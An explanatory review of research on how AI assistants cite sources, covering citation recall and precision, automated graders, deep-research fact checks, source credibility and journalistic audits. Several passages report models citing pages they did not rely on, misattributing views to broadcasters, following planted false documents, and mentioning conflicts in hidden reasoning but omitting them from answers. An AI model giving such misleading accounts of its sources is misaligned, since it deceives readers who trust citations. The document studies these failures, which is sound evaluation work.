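Liu and colleagues used the "according to" test to grade whole answers with several citations. Their first measure is

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a source

The only statements that don't need one are things like an assistant's remarks about itself and questions to the user.

Citation precision grades the links instead. Annotators decide whether each link gives its sentence full, partial or no support, and

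citation precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of links in the answer and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P counts partially supporting links, but only where the sentence's links together support all of it and none does so alone. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both links count, because a system shouldn't lose points for combining sources.

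Using both measures makes it harder for a system to score well by gaming only one. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures by taking their harmonic mean. The invented answer about the Port Ellery lighthouse has a recall of 2/4 and a precision of 2/5, so its combined score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44.

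None of the links in that answer gives partial support, but some would if the assistant joined the first two sentences into "The lighthouse first shone in 1874 and stands 41 metres tall" and kept their four links. The county history would support the date and the brochure would support the height, so both would still count and precision would stay at 2/5. Recall would fall from 2/4 to 1/3, because only one of the answer's three sentences would be fully supported. If the assistant then dropped the link to the brochure, the joined sentence would no longer be fully supported, the county history would get no credit for supporting half of it, and both scores would fall to zero. With separate sentences, dropping the same link would have left both scores at 25%. Scores of this kind therefore depend partly on how much a system puts in each sentence.

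### Four search products in early 2023

Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The 1,450 queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers graded the answers, spending about four minutes on each answer with citations. They also used a five-point scale to rate how helpful and informative each answer seemed.

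| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% became the best-known result, but it includes a much lower score from YouChat. The other three systems average 65%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them.

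Citation precision and perceived helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96 across the four products, with the most precise seeming the least helpful and the least precise the most helpful, though four data points are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern, since a page will naturally support a sentence copied from it. Bing Chat's wording was the closest to its sources. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but didn't answer the question.

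### How ALCE automated the check

Human grading is slow and expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark that uses software instead of human annotators to grade answers. Systems answer its 3,000 questions from a fixed collection of 100-word passages.

The grading relies on an entailment model, which is a language model that researchers have trained to decide whether one text implies another. For recall, ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites and asks whether together they imply the sentence. For precision, it looks for irrelevant citations. If the passages together do imply the sentence, a citation is irrelevant when

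- its passage alone doesn't imply the sentence, and
- the remaining passages still do.

If they don't imply the sentence, none of its citations count.

Gao and colleagues wanted to allow extra citations, since people often give several sources for an important claim, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't detect partial support. Suppose the joined lighthouse sentence cites the county history, the brochure and a harbour guide that now also gives 1874. ALCE marks the county history irrelevant because it doesn't support the whole sentence by itself, and the other two pages together do. It marks the harbour guide irrelevant for the same reason. But removing both would leave the date without a source. ALCE gives this sentence a precision of 1/3, while Liu and colleagues' rule gives it 3/3.

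*ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related fault in ALCE. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports one of the sentence's two claims, ALCE treats the second passage as redundant even though it is a reasonable citation. *ALiiCE* fixes this by checking citations claim by claim instead of sentence by sentence.

In 2023, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 51.1% and GPT-4 had 44.0% on questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum when they worked from five retrieved passages. With the same number of passages, recall was lower on questions that ask for a list, such as which films the actress Gong Li has appeared in, at 20.5% for ChatGPT and 25.9% for GPT-4. When ChatGPT answered the forum questions from memory and the software added citations afterwards, recall was 15.5%.

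A system can get a nearly perfect support score on ALCE by copying the top search result and citing it, so the benchmark also scores fluency and correctness. Optimizing for the support score can overstate improvement. When Gao and colleagues had the software choose the best of four drafts by ALCE's measure, recall on a set of ambiguous factual questions rose by 8.6 points when measured by ALCE but only 4.6 points when judged by people.

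### SourceCheckup and medical answers

SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether the sources cited in medical answers support the statements attached to them. According to Eswaran and colleagues, its main result was that 50–90% of the citations in long answers lacked full support, and human annotators verified this. Other accounts apply the same range to whole answers, which could mean a much lower failure rate for individual statements. If an answer makes ten statements and each independently has a 7% chance of being unsupported, about half of such answers will contain at least one unsupported statement.

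*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that valid links in SourceCheckup did not guarantee that the sources fully supported what the models said, even when the models used retrieval. The article separates three questions that a reader of a medical answer might have about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. A displayed link often shows only that the source exists, and it does not always show that reliably.

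### "Cited but Not Verified"

Many assistants now offer deep research, in which the system runs dozens of searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested 14 models on this task, using 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks.

Their software first pairs sentences with links. A parser reads the report's formatting code, builds a tree of its structure, and extracts each sentence with its citations. No language model is involved, so the same report always yields the same pairs. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also attaches it to the earlier sentences in that passage that have none. The software then fetches each page and applies three pass-or-fail checks to every pair:

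- *Link Works*: the page opens. Dead links, paywalls and blocked pages fail.
- *Relevant Content*: a model judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it is on the same topic as the sentence.
- *Fact Check*: a model judge decides whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A pair fails if the page contradicts them or omits them, or if the judge is uncertain.

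These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
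| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of citations passed the Fact Check. A reader who clicks on a few links will nearly always reach a working page, usually on the right subject, and may reasonably conclude that the report is well sourced. Only by reading the pages closely would they notice the citations that fail.

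The three open models produced a report with citations on only 17% to 40% of questions, compared with 83% to 100% for the other models. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which 130 questions can't produce, so each model may have answered only 30. In that case, Pixtral Large, one of the open models, produced five reports with citations, too few for its Fact Check score of 51.4% to be reliable.

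Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) that two models could make. Fact Check scores fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 percentage points, while the other two checks stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think that models lose track of which fact came from which page when they must combine too many pages. That is plausible, but two of the grading rules could also produce some of this pattern.

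The Fact Check evaluates each page separately. In the cycling example, each page supports half of the sentence, so both links count toward citation precision but would fail the Fact Check. Reports that draw on more pages probably contain more sentences like this. Because the two measures treat partial support differently, comparing these percentages with the 74.5% precision from 2023 doesn't show that citations have become worse.

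The parser's rule for uncited sentences also affects the score. In the original Port Ellery answer, the sentence about winter closure comes last and has no link, so it is left out of the test and two of five pairs pass. If the assistant puts it before the sentence about the lamp, the parser attaches the fishing-fleet history to both. Two of six pairs then pass, and the score falls from 40% to 33% although the sentences and links are the same. Longer passages with a single closing citation would lose points in the same way. Neither rule seems likely to explain all of GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17%, but a claim-by-claim check that considered sources together might find a smaller fall.

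To calibrate the Fact Check, Onweller and colleagues manually reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts. A sample that small can show that a judge is very unreliable, but it can't reveal a modest bias. If people agreed with 90 of 100 verdicts, for instance, the true agreement rate could easily be from 83% to 95%. The ranking of Claude Opus 4.5 well above GPT-5 Mini is probably correct, but gaps of a few points between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

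### Which sources the answers rely on

Because a page can pass all three of those checks and still be propaganda, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) graded support and source quality together in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. In the second half of 2025, they tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, using the ordinary web interfaces with search switched on. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues, with 20 on each. The researchers wrote half of the prompts as a fact-checker would and half as someone who believed the claim would.

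The study rated the cited websites using Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 outlets, and added its own categories. For example, it counted government sites and research publications as credible and known disinformation sites as not credible. A model judge then split each answer into claims and checked whether the cited pages supported them, with separate results for credible and non-credible sources.

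| Assistant | Rated sources that are credible | Claims with support from any cited source | From a credible source | From a non-credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |

GPT-5 beats GPT-4o on support from any source and loses to it on support from credible ones. The difference between the two measures is largest for local claims, where GPT-5 scored 82.7% for any source and 63.9% for credible sources. (The columns don't have quite the same base, since Qwen Chat's health answers scored higher for credible sources than for all sources, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough figure.)

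Non-credible sources were rare overall but mattered more in some cases. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Qwen Chat seldom cited non-credible sources, but in the answers where it did, about 60% of the factual claims rested on them. Such failures are hard to see in an average over all answers. The wording of the prompt had less effect on how often assistants cited non-credible sources. GPT-4o's share of these sources was 2.7% for users who believed the claim and 1.8% for fact-checkers, and the other assistants' shares hardly changed.

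If part of an answer had no citation of its own, Vykopal and colleagues compared it with every source in the conversation. This lenient rule may be one reason their support figures of 74–86% are higher than most of the Fact Check scores that Onweller and colleagues found. Shorter answers and different models may also have contributed.

Ratings of source quality also depend heavily on the criteria used. Vykopal and colleagues classed at most 1.3% of the rated sources in any assistant's health answers as non-credible. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, a study of Microsoft Copilot's answers about dietary supplements, classed 72.7% of 3,081 links as "unverified". The two studies covered different products and questions, but they also used different rules. Vykopal and colleagues left out websites that had no rating. The Copilot study counted blogs and other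 unregulated medical sites as unverified, and these made up 61.4% of all the links. It also counted supplement manufacturers' websites as verified, a classification some doctors would reject.

Both studies rate websites or types of website, not individual pages. *When fluency outpaces provenance* calls for more information about health sources, including the study's design, how current it is and which patients it covered. A respected journal may have published a small trial in the 1990s, and a rating of the journal won't show that the evidence is out of date.

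### When the source is wrong

One objection to grading support is that it rewards an assistant for repeating a source's mistake. When the assistant copied the wrong height from the Port Ellery brochure, its citation recall and citation precision both went up.

Rashkin and colleagues accept this and reply that support is only one of several things to measure. Their test treats the source as a reference and leaves its quality to a separate measure. A system can also be built to choose trustworthy sources in the first place. Separate grades for support and source quality let a developer tell whether a wrong answer came from misreporting a good page or accurately reporting a bad one. Each case requires fixing a different part of the system.

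Liu and colleagues add that a reader who opens the page can decide whether to trust it. But they also concede that users may not bother to check, particularly when an answer sounds confident, and for that reason they want answers to be as factual as possible too. The reply is much stronger for a careful reader than for one who never clicks. (Nor does a supporting page show that the model took the claim from it, which is a matter of faithfulness.)

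Separate measures also miss some errors. TREC's assessors could mark down an outdated answer because they could search a fixed collection of news articles for a later one that contradicted it. Nobody can do that for the whole web. If the misprinted brochure were on the local tourist office's website, the link would work, the page would be relevant and support the sentence, and most raters would call the site credible, but the answer would still be wrong because the lighthouse is 31 metres tall.

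## Testing whether the cited source was the one used

A model may write from memory that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1874, then cite the county history because it gives the same date. The citation passes a support check, just as it would if the model had taken the date from the county history, and the reader still gets a correct answer. But on the next question, the model's memory may be wrong. It will then give the wrong date even if its sources have the right one, whereas a model that works from its sources would get it right. It may also cite a retrieved page that contains the same mistake.

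Wallat and colleagues argue for grading citations on faithfulness as well as support, especially in law and medicine, where documents are hard to check and readers may take a citation on trust. They think a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

Systems that look for pages only after writing the answer cannot meet this standard. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system from Google. It combines the question and the finished answer into a search query, retrieves several passages and cites the highest-scoring one that contains the answer. If the model had misremembered the lighthouse's height as 41 metres, this procedure would skip every page that gives 31 and cite the tourist brochure with the misprint.

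### Moving a citation with a few words

When a model writes citations along with its answer, it takes an experiment to show whether they are faithful. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't move a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents, on real users' questions:

1. The model answers from five Wikipedia passages and marks the words that each citation covers.
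2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for that phrase.

The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. These shares exclude the second answers that didn't repeat the phrase, about a third of the total.

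The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. When any citation of such a passage counted, the rate was 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate came entirely from how the researchers had chosen the passages.

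For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the citations. This happened for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

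The gap between 57% and 9–15% may have several causes besides the change of model. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to replace the original, while Command R+ could add it to a list of citations. They also counted every second answer.

Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have used the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the doctored passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Wallat and colleagues' evidence therefore doesn't fully support their headline claim that models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations.

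Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built by rewarding the same Qwen model mainly for correct final answers. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study could detect a change of about seven percentage points, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

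### Removing or altering the source

The simplest way to test whether an answer came from the cited document is to delete the document and ask the question again. If the answer changes, it probably depended on that document. If it stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because the model could have taken the answer from its memory or from another passage.

Altering the document forces a choice between the two. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this on a large scale. In the lighthouse example, their method would go like this:

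1. The model answers "1874", a date that also appears in the retrieved passages.
2. The researchers replace 1874 with a false date, such as 1902, everywhere in the passages.
3. They ask the same question again.
4. If the model now answers "1902", it relied on the passages. If it still answers "1874", it relied on memory. The researchers discard answers that give neither date.

They ran the test on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters:

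| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Most claims followed the passages, even when the model could produce the original value without them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do this for 220 of its claims, but it switched to the false value in 191 of them. When the four larger models answered from memory, they attached citations about as often as when they used the passages, so a reader can infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

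The measured rates depend on how the researchers alter the text. An early version of the test changed the passages but left the true value in their titles, which roughly doubled the rates. The size of the change also matters. The same Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the higher rate partly reflects common sense. However, the model didn't always reject such dates. It wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, faithfully repeating an obviously false date from the two altered passages it cited.

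Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the memory claims by other methods, scoring each so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods based on deleting single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Software that checks whether the cited passage supports the claim averaged 0.53. The researchers attribute this low score to the model citing passages that agree with what it answered from memory. That would be a good explanation if the passages were unaltered, because both kinds of claims would have support and a checker should pass both. But this test used altered passages, none of which agreed with the memory claims, and a person who opened the cited passage would have seen a different date. The low score is better evidence that the checking software is weak.

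### Planting a document that conflicts with memory

In a conflict test, researchers first ask the model a question without any documents to find out whether it knows the answer. Then they give it a document written to support a false answer, rather than changing one value in an existing document, and check whether the model gives the false answer or keeps its original one.

Early results differed widely. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models answered from memory 47% of the time in a 2021 study that swapped names in existing text, but followed well-written false passages 96% of the time in a 2024 study. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, alteration tests like Abbas and colleagues' may overstate reliance on memory, because a swapped date can contradict the rest of the passage.

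How much a model relies on retrieved text depends heavily on what it already knows about the question and on its instructions. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) planted false passages for 3,629 questions about news events. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of events from before its training data ended and 92.0% of later ones, which it mostly couldn't have known about. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability but to either answer from it or not answer, adoption on the older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%.

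Newer models also tend to follow the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions all five could reliably answer without help. The models usually chose the planted answer, except on an older test with openly far-fetched claims. Only about a third of responses told the user that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge. Some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, but left it out of the answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) found the same weakness in deep research systems. A single plausible false document often led them to the wrong conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, sometimes after they had retrieved the evidence against it.

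Alteration and conflict tests are both limited because they create disagreement between the model's memory and the source. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, and either would have been enough to produce the answer, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to say that the model "used" one of them.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can try to answer that question by examining the model's internal calculations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a method called activation patching. They asked the model the same question twice, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The model normally adds a citation in the first case and ends the sentence in the second. The researchers then copied the numbers from one part of the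 model in the first run into the same part in the second run, and measured how far this moved the model toward citing:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. Suppose this preference is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after patching. The score is then 2/8, or 0.25, meaning the patched part of the model would account for a quarter of the difference in preference between the two documents.

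No single part controlled citation. Copying one part usually recovered 10–30% of the difference at most, although disrupting certain parts removed more than 60% of it. The most revealing part was an early one that matches names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model marked the second "Uganda" as a repeat, and changing that mark alone could restore or break the citation. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation depends heavily on shallow cues and may run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They also strengthened the parts involved by 20% and recovered over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which fits the idea of a parallel process.

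The design probably made name matching look more important than it is. The irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell the two documents apart. Testing a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would show whether the model also checks the content. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they studied one small model with one document at a time and didn't trace how it produced the answer itself. Such results may not apply even to similar questions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which parts of a model that favored the context switched to favoring memory when the conflict changed slightly.

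Abbas and colleagues tried a less demanding method, comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the passages. It scored about 0.79, the best of their methods, but most of the claims it flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages. They think it detects whether information was already in the model's memory rather than whether the model used that memory to produce the claim.

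### When a supporting page is enough

Many researchers would reply that readers don't need to know whether the cited source was the one used. If a librarian remembers that the lighthouse opened in 1874 and then fetches the county history to prove it, the visitor has what they need. Bohnet and colleagues take this position and accept systems that find a source after answering because, like Liu and colleagues, they want citations to let people judge the source for themselves. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separate sources that corroborate an answer from sources that contributed to it. They argue that question answering and fact-checking need only the first kind, paying authors for the use of their work needs the second, and finding the cause of a model's errors needs both.

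The reply is convincing for a careful reader who cares about one claim. But even someone who opens the link may not realize that the software picked the page because it supported the answer, and that other pages contradicted it. Faithfulness also matters when the sources change. A hospital that updates its dosing guidelines needs the assistant to follow the new document, and a support check on last year's answers can't show whether it will. In law, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) addresses models that cite a real and accurate authority on which their verdict doesn't depend. A lawyer couldn't learn from such a citation whether the verdict would survive if a court overturned that authority.

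### Why outsiders can seldom run these tests

All these tests require control over what the model reads, and some require access to its internal numbers. Users of commercial products have neither. A website's owner could change a date on their own page, but not on the other pages that an assistant retrieves. Outsiders often can't even see what the system read, which also hinders audits of Google's AI Overviews. GPT-4o seemed to leave very few relevant pages uncited in the 2025 logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, but they think the best explanation is that OpenAI disclosed its logs selectively.

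Researchers can test more through an API, the interface that companies sell to developers, because it lets them supply their own passages. But this tests the model without the rest of the product. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* that the API and ChatGPT agreed more often on which websites to cite than on the exact pages. The product's instructions also differ from the researchers', and in Lai and Huang's experiment, changing the instructions alone shifted GPT-5.1's reliance on false passages by 32 percentage points.

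## Grading answers by the standards of journalism and fact-checking

Journalists and fact-checkers can't control which sources a commercial assistant uses, but they can ask it the questions their audiences ask and judge the reply as an editor would judge a reporter's draft. An editor does more than check each sentence, because an answer can mislead even when every statement is true and well sourced. Suppose a storm has wrecked the stairs of the Port Ellery lighthouse and the tower will stay shut for a year. "It closes to visitors in winter" is still true, but a family who read only that in June could travel there and find the tower shut.

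Public broadcasters have made the most detailed case for grading AI answers by journalistic standards. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, say that what assistants include should be true, but that "it is also important to consider what they are not including". The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argues in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that the reliability of these tools now matters to the public as much as the accuracy of broadcasters or government statistics. It therefore grades the tools by the editorial standards it applies to claims by public figures.

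### True sentences that mislead

Missing context can reverse the meaning of a correct number. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change is getting better, it replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but so was the explanation that researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The answer therefore implies a share of 11%, when the share among the events investigated was 86%. A strict human grader might catch this with Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test, which fails wording that leaves out important context. Software that looks for the same numbers in the source could easily miss it.

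An answer can also be wrong because its source is out of date. Copilot generated an answer for the Canadian broadcaster CBC stating that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer accurately reported the 2023 CBC article it cited, so it would pass a check of whether the source supports it, but Sweden had joined in 2024.

An assistant can also present someone's opinion as fact. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's opinion from an interview. Methods that keep only checkable claims, such as VeriScore, might skip this sentence as an opinion and so miss the error.

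Publishers care most about answers that attribute views to them that they never expressed. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics who say that he has undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported this criticism. Such an error can damage trust in a broadcaster that has a duty to be impartial, and readers have no reason to suspect it.

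Jordaan (2026) describes similar problems in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, where chatbots get facts right but fail on context and judgment in ways that subtly legitimize conspiracy theories.

### How 22 broadcasters graded four assistants

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They chose 30 questions from their audiences' real searches, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "How did the recent LA fires start?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions. ChatGPT then ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, both now well out of date.

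In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions and another 353 to questions about local news. The main results cover only the shared questions. The journalists used five criteria:

- *Accuracy*: whether the facts were right on the day of the answer, and whether direct quotes matched the cited source.
- *Sourcing*: whether the sources supported the claims.
- *Opinion and fact*: whether the answer made clear which was which.
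- *Editorialization*: whether the assistant added a value judgment that readers could take for the broadcaster's own.
- *Context*: whether a non-expert would learn enough to understand the issue.

For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. An answer with no link to a specific page also counted as having a significant sourcing issue.

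The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue. The two middle columns leave out misquotations and sourcing, and come from the grade counts that the EBU and BBC published.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Factual accuracy | Context | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 13% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 23% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 10% | 15% |
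| All four | 45% | 17% | 14% | 31% |

When misquotations are included, the overall share of answers with significant accuracy issues rises to 20%, and the four assistants are almost level at 18–22%. Opinion presented as fact was a significant issue in 6% of answers. When lesser issues of any kind are included, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

Answers about stable facts had significant issues less often than answers about developing stories. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found a significant issue in 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

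### What the 45% contains

The combined rate counts very different faults equally. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. An answer from Gemini to the Dutch broadcaster NOS stated that Türkiye's status with the European Union was too widely known to need a link. An answer like that counts toward the 45% even if it is correct, just as the answers about the Pope do. Requiring a source even for obvious facts, as Liu and colleagues did, is defensible, but few readers would think the two faults equally serious.

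Of Gemini's answers, 76% had a significant issue, usually with sourcing. About 42% had no direct link, and 54% credited a publisher in words while linking to another site or to nothing. Only about 4% had a significant issue but no significant sourcing issue. The journalists found significant factual errors in fewer of Gemini's answers than in any other assistant's, though someone who saw only the 76% might think it got most of its facts wrong. Without Gemini, the overall rate of answers with a significant issue would be about 34% instead of 45%.

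The wording of the prompts may have made Gemini look worse. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treated their work. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by writing "according to" a broadcaster without finding its articles. People who ask a question without such a request might see fewer false attributions. On the other hand, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had access to better sources than usual.

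The press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) overstates the report's findings. Its headline continues "45% of the time", but that figure includes answers with problems such as missing links, and a missing link doesn't misrepresent anyone. A better measure of misrepresentation is the report's finding that 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content introduced significant inaccuracies into it. The broadcasters could still have made a strong case with that figure.

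### Fourteen ways to get a source wrong

The EBU and BBC published a companion guide for developers and newsrooms, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the failures the journalists found. It lists 14 kinds of sourcing error in five groups:

| Group | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Key claims have no source | Copilot gave no sources for its answer on whether Orbán is a dictator |
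| Sources are irrelevant, out of date or unsuitable | Copilot reported a current bird flu vaccine trial on the strength of a 2006 article |
| The source doesn't contain the claim | ChatGPT gave figures for China's exports, many of which were in neither of its sources |
| The source is hard to find, open or check | ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article that doesn't exist |
| The answer describes its sources wrongly | Gemini listed causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News" and cited five pages, none from CBC |

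Citation recall covers the first and third groups, and automatic link checks cover part of the fourth. Ratings of whole websites cover part of the second, but they would miss the 2006 article, which the BBC published, and might miss a satirical column in a respected newspaper.

Such measures can easily miss errors in how an answer describes its sources. In the answer about the fires, Gemini credited a claim about climate change to CBC but linked to the American broadcaster NPR. If the NPR page contains the claim, a grader who checks only the substance will pass the sentence, even though it names the wrong news organization. In another case, Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not made one.

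Some of the classes require judgment. The toolkit counts both too many and too few sources as errors. It also counts the use of sources with weak editorial control, a class it describes as "inherently a question of judgement". One broadcaster marked ChatGPT down for citing a Reddit thread on why eastern Germans vote for the far-right AfD party, and several complained about heavy use of Wikipedia. An editor would want better sources for a news report, but a reader might find Reddit or Wikipedia useful as a starting point.

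Feedback from the journalists suggests that checking one answer at this level could take several hours, compared with about four minutes for Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers. The extra time lets the journalists check whether an answer is out of date or one-sided, which is impossible from the cited page alone.

### Whether the assistants had improved

The BBC had run a smaller study by itself, using answers from December 2024. Its graders were BBC journalists with expertise in the topics (Owen, 2025). They found significant issues in 51% of answers overall, with rates ranging from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini (Tobitt, 2025).

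The EBU and BBC compared those 362 answers with the 237 that the BBC graded in 2025. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Context problems fell from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a change that small could be due to chance with samples of this size.

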